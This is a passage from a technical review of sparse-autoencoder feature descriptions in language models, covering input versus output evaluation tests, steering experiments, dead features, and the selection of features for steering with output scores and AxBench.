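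For Gemma's residual features, combining all the raw evidence in one prompt scored 66.6% on the input test and 64.9% on the output test, about ten and eight points above the best single method on each. But for Llama's neurons, VocabProj alone had a higher output score than any ensemble, and Transluce's variant of MaxAct had the highest input score. On the output test for Gemma's residual features, VocabProj and TokenChange together reached 63.0%, and adding activating texts raised this by only 1.9 points.

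Ensemble Concat, which joins the finished descriptions, does best on the output test for SAE features in Gemma and Llama but can do badly on the input test. For Gemma's MLP features it scores 31.6% on that test, although it contains the MaxAct description, which scores 50.4% alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that long descriptions help on the input test and concise ones on the output test. This seems the wrong way round, because Ensemble Concat's three descriptions are normally longer than the one or two sentences that Ensemble Raw produces. More likely, the three descriptions give the judge more words to match on the output test, but on the input test they lead Gemini to write some of its five sentences about things the feature promotes but doesn't respond to.

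Combining evidence also helped in work on image models. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes features by steering the model and asking it what it sees. One of its metrics is the probability that an activating image ranks above a non-activating one, where 0.5 is chance. Descriptions from steering alone scored below 0.7, while those from steering combined with the top activating images scored above 0.8.

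VocabProj's output scores are lowest in the early layers and gradually improve with depth, as expected, since the method ignores later layers. Output scores are also much lower for MLP features than for residual features. MaxAct's 35.1% for Gemma's MLP features is indistinguishable from guessing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP layers change the residual stream gradually and so may be harder to steer with. But the test adjusts each clamp until the next-token probabilities change by a set amount, so a weak effect can't be the whole explanation. The effect of an MLP feature may be harder to recognise as a theme.

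### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues had already built a graded test of output descriptions. They call it intervention scoring, and it measures how much more probable a description $z$ becomes to another language model when that model reads steered text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{steered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big].$$

The scorer is the base version of Llama-3.1 8B. Its prompt is a passage followed by a statement that the passage contains "an amplified amount of" something. The researchers look up the probability the scorer assigns to the description in that slot. If steering makes "fruits and vegetables" three times as probable there, the score is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

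For each feature, they collect 40 passages of real text that activate it and cut each one off at the first token that does so. They steer additively from that token onwards while the model writes up to eight tokens. They use ten passages to generate the description, showing the explainer only the next tokens that gain the most probability, and the other 30 for scoring. Gur-Arieh's group uses the same three prompts for every feature, which is simpler but may test a feature in contexts where it normally plays no role.

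In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, SAE features scored higher than features of a randomly initialised SAE, and real descriptions scored higher than shuffled ones. Scores were higher in later layers, but random features had no describable effect even in those layers.

Paulo and colleagues also compared intervention scores with an input-based measure called fuzzing. In fuzzing, a scorer sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marks fit the description. At layer 32, the correlation between the two scores was slightly negative.

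Each feature had two descriptions, one written from activating texts and scored by fuzzing, the other written from the effects of steering and scored by intervention. The correlation between the scores therefore suggests that features whose inputs are hard to describe tend to have effects that are slightly easier to describe. It doesn't show that a single description which predicts inputs well predicts outputs badly. The result is also specific to that layer. Early layers showed little correlation because their intervention scores were low throughout, and the researchers couldn't explain why layer 41 also showed little.

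The two kinds of score can diverge, as they do for one feature in layer 32. The feature makes the model write words related to reputation, but the texts that activate it share no simple pattern except that such words are likely to come next. Its input description scored 0.6 on a test of whether it could pick out activating passages, where chance is 0.5.

### Easy contrasts and a low pass mark

The input test only checks which of the two averages is higher, so a description passes whether they are 0.1 and 0 or 40 and 0. Unrelated sentences usually leave an SAE feature inactive, so one word that happens to activate it in one of the five activating sentences is enough to pass. For a feature that responds only to "sushi", the description "food" could pass if Gemini happened to mention sushi.

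*From Input to Output* uses a harder test. It measures how reliably the description's example texts activate the feature, which would show that "food" is too broad. It also replaces the unrelated sentences with sentences that are close in meaning but shouldn't activate the feature.

The output test has the same weakness because its two distractors are random. A judge can tell a feature for epidemics from one for cookery and one for software while knowing little about any of them. Features with similar decoder directions would be better distractors. Paulo and colleagues propose using such features to find counterexamples for input tests, and cite earlier findings that many descriptions can't distinguish between very similar features. A score of 56.5% against random distractors is therefore little evidence of whether a description could help someone choose between ten features related to illness.

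The output test also doesn't check whether a feature promotes or suppresses what its label describes. Half of the texts come from negative clamping, which can fill them with whatever the feature suppresses, so the label "apologies" could pass the test even if the feature suppresses apologies. *From Input to Output* uses a score that subtracts points when a description lists a suppressed token as promoted.

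A test can also drop the forced choice. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) steers the model as it continues "I think that", then grades the text for the described concept and for fluency. It combines the grades with a harmonic mean, which is low if either grade is low, so a model that only repeats the right word scores low. The paper bases its descriptions on activating texts for early layers and on promoted tokens for later ones, so scores for different layers test different kinds of description.

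### The judge and the promoted words

Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output test is fairly noisy, so they use several prompts and thousands of features. This makes the averages usable, but the result for a single feature is still unreliable, since a useless description passes one time in three. Repeating the test with new distractors would help. If the runs were independent, a useless description would pass three in a row only about 4% of the time.

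The researchers checked the judge, GPT-4o mini, by having three graduate students do the same matching task for 100 features. They then applied a statistical test of whether a model can replace human annotators, which the model can pass even if it does slightly worse than the humans. GPT-4o mini passed against all three students, with a p-value of 0.03, and was better at the task than they were. However, all the descriptions came from VocabProj, so this check can't show whether the judge is biased toward some methods.

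The steering test may favour descriptions based on the tokens a feature promotes. The judge's prompt includes instructions to look for the literal words of the description as well as its themes, and a warning that noisy texts may still contain the keywords. Steering raises the probability of the same tokens that a VocabProj description summarises. TokenChange is even closer to the test because it, too, clamps the feature in unrelated text.

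Some of this advantage is legitimate, since a good description of a feature's output should predict the words that appear. But repeated words can also let an incomplete description pass. The feature that promotes units of time after the names of events would probably fill steered text with words like "weeks" and "months", so "time measurement" could pass even though it doesn't mention events. A useful control would be a program that only counts the description's words in each set of texts. If the program chose correctly as often as the judge, the test would be measuring little more than vocabulary.

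The input test has the opposite bias. Gemini has to use the description's words in its sentences, and MaxAct descriptions come from the texts that activate the feature. But shared words can't explain everything, or VocabProj would not have scored 7.6 points lower than MaxAct on Llama's residual features.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also ran a human evaluation that doesn't depend on the judge. Six graduate students rated how well descriptions of 100 Gemma 2 2B features fitted each feature's inputs and its effects on text. MaxAct did better on inputs, VocabProj on outputs, and the ensemble of all three methods did best on both.

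This is the best evidence that the overall pattern isn't an artefact of the judge, but VocabProj's lead on outputs was smaller than the researchers expected. They suggest that people struggle to notice subtle changes spread over many texts, and point out that GPT-4o mini had outperformed people at matching. The smaller lead could also be explained by the judge giving too much credit for matching keywords. The researchers raise a similar doubt about MaxAct's success on inputs, because the students compared its descriptions with the same data used to produce them.

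### Shortcuts in other scores

Older input-based scores can be high even when the explanation is ignored, a problem that the two tests avoid. The fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia use activating examples of 17 tokens, with the strongest activation always on the ninth. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports that a rule based on this layout identified the correct examples with a balanced accuracy of 0.969 without using the explanation, while language models that read the explanations reached 0.838. A high score on such data is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is good, although the study did not show that the flaw changes how features rank. The input test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues has no such layout because Gemini writes new sentences for each description.

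Low scores are ambiguous too. In *how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature*, a post on the forum LessWrong, two labelling methods that used different evidence got nearly the same scores, all close to chance. The post concludes that either the labels or the benchmarks were faulty. Similarly, MaxAct's output score for Gemma's MLP features may be near chance because the descriptions are wrong, or because the steered texts contain nothing that any description could match. Testing a description written from the steered texts themselves would help show which, because if even that description scores near chance, the texts are the problem.

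## When the input and output descriptions disagree

When a feature's two descriptions don't match, both may still be correct, as with the feature that responds to business competition and promotes words about war. In other cases one description is wrong, or one is just broader than the other. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions by hand for 100 random SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, half from the residual stream and half from MLP outputs. They found four kinds of relation:

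| Relation | Share | How the descriptions compare |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | The promoted tokens closely resemble the tokens in the activating texts |
| Composition | 23% | The descriptions cover different aspects that make sense together |
| Abstraction | 23% | The promoted tokens express a broader concept than the activating texts |
| Different | 13% | The descriptions have no clear relation |

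These shares cover only descriptions that passed both the input test and the output test, so they don't describe all features. That filter probably favours similar pairs, since a description written from activating texts is more likely to pass the output test if the feature promotes what it responds to. The sample is also small, with 95% intervals of roughly 32% to 51% for "similar" and 8% to 21% for "different".

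*From Input to Output* reports a higher rate of disagreement. Among Gemma Scope features with reliable input and output descriptions, 70.7% had descriptions that weren't equivalent in meaning. The paper's stricter input test favors narrow input descriptions, which are less likely to match the output, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

### An example of each relation

Feature 4878, from a layer 3 MLP SAE, has similar input and output descriptions. Its MaxAct description is about genres of storytelling, and its VocabProj description is also about genres, especially "dramatic, horror, and suspenseful narratives". One label can cover both descriptions. But this is an early layer of a model with tied embeddings, so the promoted tokens may only repeat the input.

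Feature 5635, which is active on the names of events and promotes units of time, is the example of composition. Neither description is a good label alone, because "time measurement" poorly describes the texts that activate the feature and "political events" is a poor predictor of what steering with it does.

Feature 10714, from layer 21 of the residual stream, is an example of abstraction. Its VocabProj description is birdwatching and ornithology in general, but the texts that activate it cover a narrower subject. The narrower description better predicts when the feature is active, though the broader one may better predict the effect of steering with it. Some of the abstraction may come from the method, because a token list has no context. A feature that promotes " bird" only in reports of sightings would have the same list as one that promotes it everywhere.

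Feature 1450, from the layer 19 MLP, is the example of a "different" pair. Its MaxAct description is "notable locations, organizations, or events", while its VocabProj description is about self-reflection, purpose and generalisation. These descriptions don't establish that the feature has two unrelated functions. The MaxAct description is vague enough to fit much of the text in any newspaper. The TokenChange description mentions the word "general", so VocabProj's explainer may have read a philosophical theme into a few forms of one word. A "different" pair is therefore a reason to check the underlying texts and tokens.

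### Why the two sides can differ

**The encoder and decoder have different jobs.** The encoder has to distinguish a feature from the others, while the decoder has to help rebuild the activation. Suppose two features have the overlapping decoder directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. If the first feature's encoder direction were also $(1, 0)$, it would respond whenever the second feature was present. The direction $e_1 = (1, -0.75)$ avoids this:

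$$e_1 \cdot d_1 = 1, \qquad e_1 \cdot d_2 = 0.6 - 0.6 = 0 .$$

The cosine similarity between $e_1$ and $d_1$ is 0.8, about the typical value in Gemma-2-9B. Yet this encoder detects exactly what its decoder writes, so a similarity below 1 doesn't prove that the encoder and decoder represent different things. They can differ when two patterns usually occur together. A feature can then detect one pattern and write both, and the unembedding may respond mainly to the one it doesn't detect.

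Because the model predicts the next token, its activation at a word contains information about both that word and what is likely to follow. Feature 2896 in the layer 8 SAE for GPT-2 small seems to connect the two. In an enrichment test, it scored high for common boys' names and low for girls' names, which suggests a feature for male names. But the common boys' names aren't its most promoted tokens. It also promotes rarer male names and titles like "Mr", and its ten most suppressed tokens are largely female terms. In text, it is often active on punctuation after "he" or "his".

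One feature's input description is "punctuation after a male pronoun", and its output description is "male words over female words". These seem to describe different features, but they fit together if the feature helps the model keep referring to the same man after a comma or full stop. This hypothesis is based on the token scores and some trial prompts, and ablating the feature at those punctuation marks would test it. The negative list rarely matters, but it does here because "promotes male words" leaves out the feature's apparent suppression of female words.

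By contrast, the input and output descriptions of feature 18206 in the same SAE agree suspiciously well. The feature promotes girls' names and is often active on them, although one girl's name rarely follows another directly. It is especially active on the second piece of a name that the tokenizer has split, such as "ole" in "Carole", which becomes " Car" and "ole". It is also active on the single token " Carol", but not on "ole" by itself.

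Plausibly, the feature helps assemble the pieces into a representation of the whole name. Because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, such a feature would have girls' names at the top of its logit profile even if it did not make the model more likely to write them.

**The effect may come through later layers.** A feature can matter because later positions in the text attend to the position where it is active. Besides query specialists, Liu and Deng identify key hubs. A feature is a key hub if, in at least one head of the next layer, the ten features that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their attention on average. In the same kind of ablation test, removing the key hub changed the incoming attention more than removing the comparison feature in 88% to 98% of pairs, typically by a factor of 9 to 37. The input description of such a feature could be accurate while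 its promoted tokens are noise.

**The top texts show only part of the feature's range.** MaxAct summarises the strongest activations, which may share a topic that weaker ones lack. Descriptions can also suggest distinctions that the activations don't support. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) tested five features from one SAE whose descriptions all concerned coffee, using groups of words chosen to fit each description. All five features activated on every group, and their activation patterns didn't help tell them apart. If such a description disagrees with a list of promoted tokens, the disagreement may come entirely from the description's wording.

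### Steering across a range of strengths

Researchers often label a feature from the texts that activate it most, steer with it at one strength, and treat a sensible result as confirmation of the label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that this examines only one cell of a larger grid. Its columns are positive and negative steering strengths, and its rows are one feature, several features together, and random directions.

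The experiments used Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model answered 20 introspective prompts, such as "what fascinates you?", and 20 practical ones, such as requests for recipes. Features were ranked by how much more active they were on answers with the model's typical introspective vocabulary than on the rest. Steering then added $c\,\hat d$ at every position, where $\hat d$ is the decoder direction scaled to length 1. The coefficient $c$ ranged up to ±1,000 in Qwen (where the average activation vector had a length of about 1,577), ±400 in Gemma (about 772) and ±10 in Llama (about 35).

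Their main example is Qwen feature 26221. They labelled it "AI self-disclaimer" because its top texts tended to open with phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They steered it on eight questions about the model's identity, with 12 answers per question at each strength:

| Coefficient | Answers with a disclaimer | Vocabulary diversity relative to unsteered text | Answers without heavy repetition |
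|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 1 | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| +1,000 | 0% | 0.16 | 0% |

Amplifying the feature at +500 made disclaimers much rarer. If the feature promoted them, they should have stayed near their already high rate. The model instead adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher, with phrases like "I ponder on the nature of thought", and introspective words rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes when the feature is active in ordinary text but not what changing it does.

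The drop in disclaimers at both positive and negative values is weak evidence for this, because any strong enough disturbance could disrupt a model's usual answer. The new voice is better evidence because it is specific, but only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of heavy repetition.

The original label may also be part of the problem. The researchers gave the four strongest texts to two Claude Opus 4.7 labellers, and neither suggested "AI self-disclaimer". Both described introspective reflection on personal thoughts and growth, which predicts a contemplative voice quite well. Two labellers given texts steered at +500 independently wrote "introspective philosophical contemplation framing applied indiscriminately to any topic". Labellers could have noticed the "any topic" part only in the steered texts, which included recipes and car repairs, because the top texts were all answers to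 introspective prompts. Much of the apparent disagreement may therefore come from a poor input label and a narrow choice of texts.

The Gemma result is cleaner. Feature 3997 had a similar label, "AI self-disclaimer plus human-comparison". At a coefficient of −200, the share of answers written mainly as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%, while the share with a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%. Vocabulary diversity stayed at 0.98 of its normal level, and 88.9% of the answers had no heavy repetition. At least 61% of the answers must have had both the "we" voice and a disclaimer, although Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the change as one voice replacing the other.

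The original label was also partly right, since suppressing a disclaimer feature should reduce disclaimers, but it did not predict the "we". That voice appeared when the researchers pushed against the decoder direction. A large enough push is equivalent to giving the feature a negative activation, which an SAE feature never has. The voice may therefore be an effect of the opposite direction and have little to do with what the feature does when active.

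The other rows of the grid cover effects that no description of a single feature would include. The researchers suppressed feature 26221 in Qwen together with two others, labelled "philosophy-of-mind" and "wonder/cosmos". At −500, the answers sometimes kept the outline of a recipe but filled it with invented codes, in text such as "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY". Their detector found such codes in 7 of 72 answers. It found them in 1 of 90 answers when the researchers suppressed only the philosophy feature, strongly enough to distort the activations by about the same amount, and in 6 of 2,400 when they used random directions. Suppressing five other groups of three features produced no such codes in 360 answers, but damaged the text in other ways.

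Three features with introspective labels therefore also seem to help keep recipes coherent, at least in combination. The evidence that the combination matters is mixed. In Llama, strongly suppressing one feature damaged 12.5% of practical answers, while suppressing three with a similar overall distortion damaged 20.8%, but the margins of error overlap heavily. Random directions of that size damaged none of the answers.

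It is unclear how common such switches of voice are. A search of 12,000 texts generated with the 50 top-ranked Qwen features flagged one new candidate, which turned out to be repeated words separated by commas. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen don't take this as evidence that switches are rare, because Qwen's text was already repetitive at the strengths that changed its style. Standard checks for loops missed much of this repetition. For feature 26221 at +500, the checks found no degenerate answers, although vocabulary diversity had fallen by more than half.

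### Reviving "dead" features

Some features, known as dead features, have an output description but no input description, because no text in the search collection activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that up to 29% of the features in some Gemma 2 SAEs are dead. They used output descriptions to look for inputs that would activate these features. For each dead feature, they had Gemini write 150 sentences from the descriptions and built 1,450 short sequences from the top and bottom tokens. They counted a feature as revived if any of these prompts activated it.

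They sampled 1,850 dead features from Gemma 2 2B, divided equally between MLP and residual SAEs, which should mean 925 of each. They report reviving 85 MLP features (9.1%) and 491 residual features (62%). The first percentage is about right, but 491 out of 925 is 53%. A rate of 62% would require a sample of about 792 residual features, and they don't explain the difference. Their other percentages fit a total of 576 revived features, of which 423 (73%) responded to the start-of-text token followed by a single token from the list, and 70 (12%) to one of Gemini's sentences.

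A revived feature isn't permanently inactive, but it may still have no role in ordinary text. A start token and one word make an unusual input with almost no context. With tied embeddings, a promoted token could also activate the feature simply because the token's input vector resembles the feature's directions. The researchers also didn't try the same number of random tokens as a control, so it's hard to know how much the promoted tokens helped.

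Responses to isolated tokens can still be informative. The agent in *From Input to Output* can place candidate tokens from the whole vocabulary after a start token and see which ones activate a feature. On 100 Gemma Scope features, input descriptions based on this method initially scored 72.7%, compared with 82.1% for descriptions based on Neuronpedia's activating texts. After the agent refined both sets, the scores were 88.5% and 91.4%. Scanning the vocabulary also shows whether a feature responds more to its promoted tokens than to others.

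The 70 features that responded to Gemini's sentences are more convincing, though they are only about 4% of the sample. One is feature 64628 in layer 23, which VocabProj described as "gaming, focusing on players, gameplay, and game mechanics". A line about player agency and branching narratives activated it, and amplifying it produced text about game tutorials, game balance and FIFA 22. This feature could be too rare to have activated in the original search, which covered about 3 million tokens. To show that it has a natural use, researchers would need to find it active in a larger collection of real text, then check whether removing it there makes the model's predictions worse.

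### Resolving a mismatch

When two descriptions disagree, the cheapest checks use evidence that is already on the dashboard:

1. **Compare the texts with the tokens.** Ignore both written descriptions at first. If either kind of evidence has no clear pattern, its description is probably the problem.
2. **Look at what follows the peak token.** If promoted tokens often come next in the activating texts, the feature probably helps to predict them. "Inauguration" followed by "Day" would explain feature 5635.
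3. **Read examples of medium and weak activation.** A topic that disappears outside the top examples doesn't belong in the description.
4. **Ablate the feature where it is naturally active.** Measure which next-token logits fall. If they aren't the ones in the logit profile, later layers are probably responsible, and the description should use the measured changes.
5. **Steer at several strengths in both directions.** Compare the results with random directions of the same length, and measure repetition as well as looking for the expected words.

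The link between the input and output descriptions needs its own test, because an explainer can invent a connection between any two themes. *From Input to Output* tests the link using interventions in texts that activate the feature. A language model rates how well the evidence supports the proposed link from 1 to 5, and a rating of at least 4 passes. For 40 features, two SAE researchers who couldn't see these ratings agreed with the pass or fail decision in 95.0% and 92.5% of cases. A second language model agreed with the first in only 80.4% of cases, so one model's verdict isn't conclusive.

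A stricter test checks a prediction that follows from the link but from neither the input nor the output description alone. If feature 5635 promotes units of time after the names of events, ablating it after "Inauguration" should lower the logit of " Day" more than ablating an unrelated feature would. If it doesn't, the combined description shouldn't include the link.

The results determine how much the description should include:

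| Result | Description |
|---|---|
| Both sides show the same concept, and ablation confirms the effect | One label |
| The sides differ, and ablation in activating text supports a link | Both halves in one sentence: "after the name of an event, promotes units of time" |
| One side is broader than the other | Both scopes: "active on X, promotes Y in general" |
| Each half passes its own test, but the link fails | Two separate statements, with no "because" or "in order to" |
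| Only one side is interpretable | That half alone, marked as input or output, with the other marked as unknown |

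## Choosing features for steering

Someone who wants a model to write about hair has to pick one feature from a dictionary of 16,000 or more. Most people choose a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents SAEs for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, describes two common approaches. Contrastive methods pick the features whose activations differ most between texts with and without the desired property. Automatic interpretation methods search descriptions that an explainer model has written from the texts that activate each feature. With either approach, people only see a feature's effect on the output once they steer with it.

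Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that much of the disappointment with SAE steering comes from choosing the wrong features. They give each feature an input score, which measures how well its promoted tokens match the tokens that activate it, and an output score, which measures whether amplifying the feature makes its promoted tokens likely. They recommend steering with features that have high output scores.

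### The input score and the output score

Both scores use the 20 highest tokens of the logit profile, a set written here as $L$. For the input score, the researchers take 20 to 100 texts from Neuronpedia that strongly activate the feature, and collect the most activating token of each text in a set $T$. The score is the share of these tokens that are also in $L$:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L\}|}{|T|}.$$

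The output score needs an intervention:

1. Run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience,".
2. Find the token in $L$ that the model ranks highest as the next token, and note its rank $r$ and probability $p$.
3. Calculate the rank-weighted probability $P = (1 - r/V)\,p$, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary.
4. Amplify the feature by adding ten times the activation of the most active feature at that position, and repeat steps 2 and 3.
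5. Subtract the first result from the second:

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{normal}}.$$

On a neutral prompt, $P_{\text{normal}}$ is close to zero, so one amplified run per feature is enough. Each run takes about six seconds on an A40 GPU, so a dictionary of 16,384 features takes roughly 27 hours.

The rank weight makes almost no difference to the output score. Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens, so the weight reduces the probability of a token ranked 1,000th by only 0.4%, and that probability is already very small. The output score is therefore nearly the same as the probability of the most likely promoted token. A score of 0.8 means that the amplified model would continue "In my experience," with one particular token about 80% of the time.

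This scoring favours features that promote one word over features that promote a whole topic. A feature that divided all the probability evenly among its top 20 tokens would score only 0.05, even though every token the model produced would be on the list. The few published examples fit this pattern. A layer 19 feature for "profile" in various spellings scores 0.734, while one for "crime", "corruption", "violence" and "fraud" scores 0.451. A layer 18 feature for "activism" and "protest" scores 0.142. Partition features and suppression features would score near zero however strong their effects were.

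### The "primary" and "hair" features

Feature 9508 in layer 8 has five spellings of "primary" at the top of its profile, and feature 8827 in layer 22 has five spellings of "hair". Judging by these tokens alone, both should steer equally well. Their scores are very different:

| | "primary" | "hair" |
|---|---|---|
| Input score | 0.822 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.808 |

Arad and colleagues used both features to steer the model's continuation of "She saw a". At the best steering strength, the hair feature produced "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess, but her hair was hers". At a higher strength, the model just repeated "hair".

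The "primary" feature had no visible effect at low strength. At medium strength, the model wrote about a teacher, which the researchers also count as no effect. At high strength, it repeated "school" and occasionally wrote "primary school". The researchers describe this as text that continues from the word "primary".

The feature probably represents the current word, and later layers use it to predict the next one. "Primary" would still top the logit profile because Gemma 2 has tied embeddings. The feature therefore does affect the output, but it affects the prediction of "school", which isn't among its top five tokens. The mention of a teacher may also be a weak sign of this effect, although one sentence isn't enough to tell.

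A near-zero output score therefore means only that the top tokens of a feature's profile don't describe its effect on that prompt; the feature may still have one. Arad and colleagues would discard feature 9508, although someone who wanted text about schools might be able to use it. TokenChange would be more likely to find this use because it measures logit changes across the whole vocabulary.

### Scores across layers

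The researchers scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 6,800 in total. In the first half of both models, input scores are high and output scores are near zero. Both scores are low in the layers that follow, until output scores rise in the last third and input scores fall to near zero. This resembles the pattern in Liu and Deng's tests, where Gemma's logit profiles were most coherent near the two ends of the model.

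The high input scores in early layers partly reflect tied embeddings. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose embeddings are untied, an early feature could respond to one specific word and still have an input score of zero. A feature with clear inputs can also have a low input score if it promotes different tokens from the ones it is active on. For example, feature 5635 is active on the names of events and promotes units of time, so its input score should be near zero.

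Few features score high on both measures. When the researchers steered with some that do, the model tended to write words that commonly follow the top token:

| Layer and feature | Top token | Input score | Output score | Word in the steered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 6824 | "have" | 0.911 | 0.126 | "been" |
| 13, 9105 | "entered" | 0.778 | 0.387 | "into" |
| 17, 15607 | "LONG" | 0.867 | 0.354 | "term" |
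| 18, 6820 | "contact" | 0.867 | 0.215 | "lenses" |
| 20, 448 | "missions" | 0.867 | 0.299 | "statement" |

These features behave like the primary feature, except that the following word is also among their 20 top tokens and so counts towards the output score. Someone who used feature 6820 to get text about social contact would instead get text about contact lenses.

To check this pattern more widely, the researchers used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance:

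$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

They calculated this measure between each feature's top token and the tokens the feature generated. Features with input scores of at least 0.1 had significantly higher values, whatever their output scores. Features with high output scores and low input scores had negative values on average, probably because they generate the top token itself, and a word rarely follows itself. The comparison covers only 100 to 200 word pairs per model, but it suggests choosing features with a high output score and a low input score, at least when the aim is to produce the words at the top of the profile.

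### Generation success

To test whether the output score predicts steering, the researchers used each feature to steer the model as it continued 50 neutral openings by up to 20 tokens each. They measured generation success, the average number of tokens from $L$ per text. They tried 12 strengths for each feature and dropped any that gave a generation success above 3. From the rest, they chose the strength with the highest ratio of generation success to perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under Gemma 2 9B.

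Without filtering features by output score, average generation success was about 0.5 to 0.6. Requiring an output score of at least 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised the average by around 0.4. With a threshold of 0.9, the average was 1.1 to 1.4. Random subsets of the same sizes showed no significant improvement.

Part of this gain comes from excluding features in early layers. Using only features from layers 16 to 25 of the 2B model and 24 to 41 of the 9B model gives a generation success of about 0.8 before filtering by output score. This rule requires no intervention and accounts for roughly 30% to 45% of the full improvement. Filtering these late-layer features by output score raises the average from about 0.8 to the same 1.1 to 1.4.

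The test is partly circular because generation success counts the same 20 tokens that define the output score. A feature passes the 0.9 threshold when amplification makes one of those tokens almost certain, so it isn't surprising that they appear in its steered text. The result shows that a measurement on one short prompt carries over to other openings and longer texts, but not that those texts express the intended concept. A feature that reliably produced text about schools would get no credit if "school" was missing from its list.

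### The AxBench results

A better test needs a judge that doesn't use the token list. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that compares ways of steering a model towards a concept. A language model gives each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, for fluency and for following the user's instruction. The final score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. Wu and colleagues found that prompting outperformed every other method and that SAEs did poorly.

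Arad and colleagues repeated the SAE test on Gemma-2-9B-it, using 1,000 pairs of a concept and a feature from layers 20 and 31. Their results appear below with the scores that Wu's group had published for other methods:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | 0.322 | 0.158 |
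| SAE, as published by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE rerun, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE rerun, output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| SAE rerun, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE rerun, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

LoRA finetunes a small set of added weights, and LoReFT learns an edit to the model's activations. ReFT-r1 learns from labelled examples to detect a concept and steer towards it. DiffMean steers with the difference between the model's average activations on two groups of texts.

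Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement and conclude that well-chosen SAE features can compete with supervised methods. They measure the improvement against the published SAE scores, but their own unfiltered rerun already scored higher than those. Compared with the rerun, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31, where three quarters of the total gain was already present without filtering.

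The researchers suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain the higher unfiltered scores. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, while the benchmark normally uses a GPT-4o model. They copied the scores for rival methods from the earlier work, so those methods might also have scored higher in the new setup. At layer 31, the unfiltered SAE features nearly matched ReFT-r1's published score, so the small lead after filtering is weak evidence that the filtered features steer better than ReFT-r1.

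The researchers also say that their features reach 90.7% of the best method's performance at layer 20. That figure matches a comparison with LoRA, which scored 0.602, but neither LoRA nor ReFT-r1 is the best method in the table. Compared with ReFT-r1, which scored 0.630, the figure would be 86.7%.

**Filtering also removes concepts.** Each concept in this test comes with one feature, so discarding the feature leaves that concept out of the average. Arad and colleagues don't report how many concepts remained, but their scores put a limit on the number. If a share $q$ of the concepts survived the 0.1 threshold at layer 20, and no score can be negative, then

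$$0.546\,q \le 0.293, \qquad q \le 0.54 .$$

The filter must therefore have removed at least 46% of the concepts at layer 20 and, by the same calculation, at least 18% at layer 31, assuming the filtered and unfiltered averages use the same runs. The true shares are probably higher, because they would equal these minimums only if every removed concept had scored exactly zero.

The rival methods' averages cover the full set of concepts. If the removed concepts counted as failures, the SAE score at layer 20 would be 0.293 or less, since filtering doesn't improve the result for any concept. A fairer comparison would score the rival methods on only the concepts that remained after filtering, or replace each rejected feature with another one for the same concept. A large dictionary may well contain such replacements, but the experiment didn't include a search for them.

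The results are still useful to someone who can choose freely among features, because they suggest that a feature with an output score above 0.1 will probably steer better than an average one. They don't show that SAEs can cover an arbitrary list of concepts as well as a supervised method can.

### Predicting steering with and without the profile

The logit profile can suggest which words a feature will produce, but the primary and hair features show that you can't reliably predict from it whether those words will appear. A high input score is a warning sign that they may not, as is an early layer in a model with tied embeddings, and both can be checked without an intervention.

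For features near the output, the profile alone might predict much of the output score, because the direct effect there is close to the total effect. When steering is very strong, the decoder direction also dominates the final vector, so the result depends mostly on how concentrated the normalised profile is. One could test this by adding the direct effect to the logits from one normal run and comparing the predicted output score with the measured one. Arad and colleagues don't report such a comparison, so it is unclear how much the intervention adds for features in the last layers.

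It is also possible to use an intervention without the profile. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, select features by how much they change the shape of the next-token distribution, regardless of which tokens are affected. They average the negative log probabilities of the $k$ most likely tokens,

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k}\ln p_j ,$$

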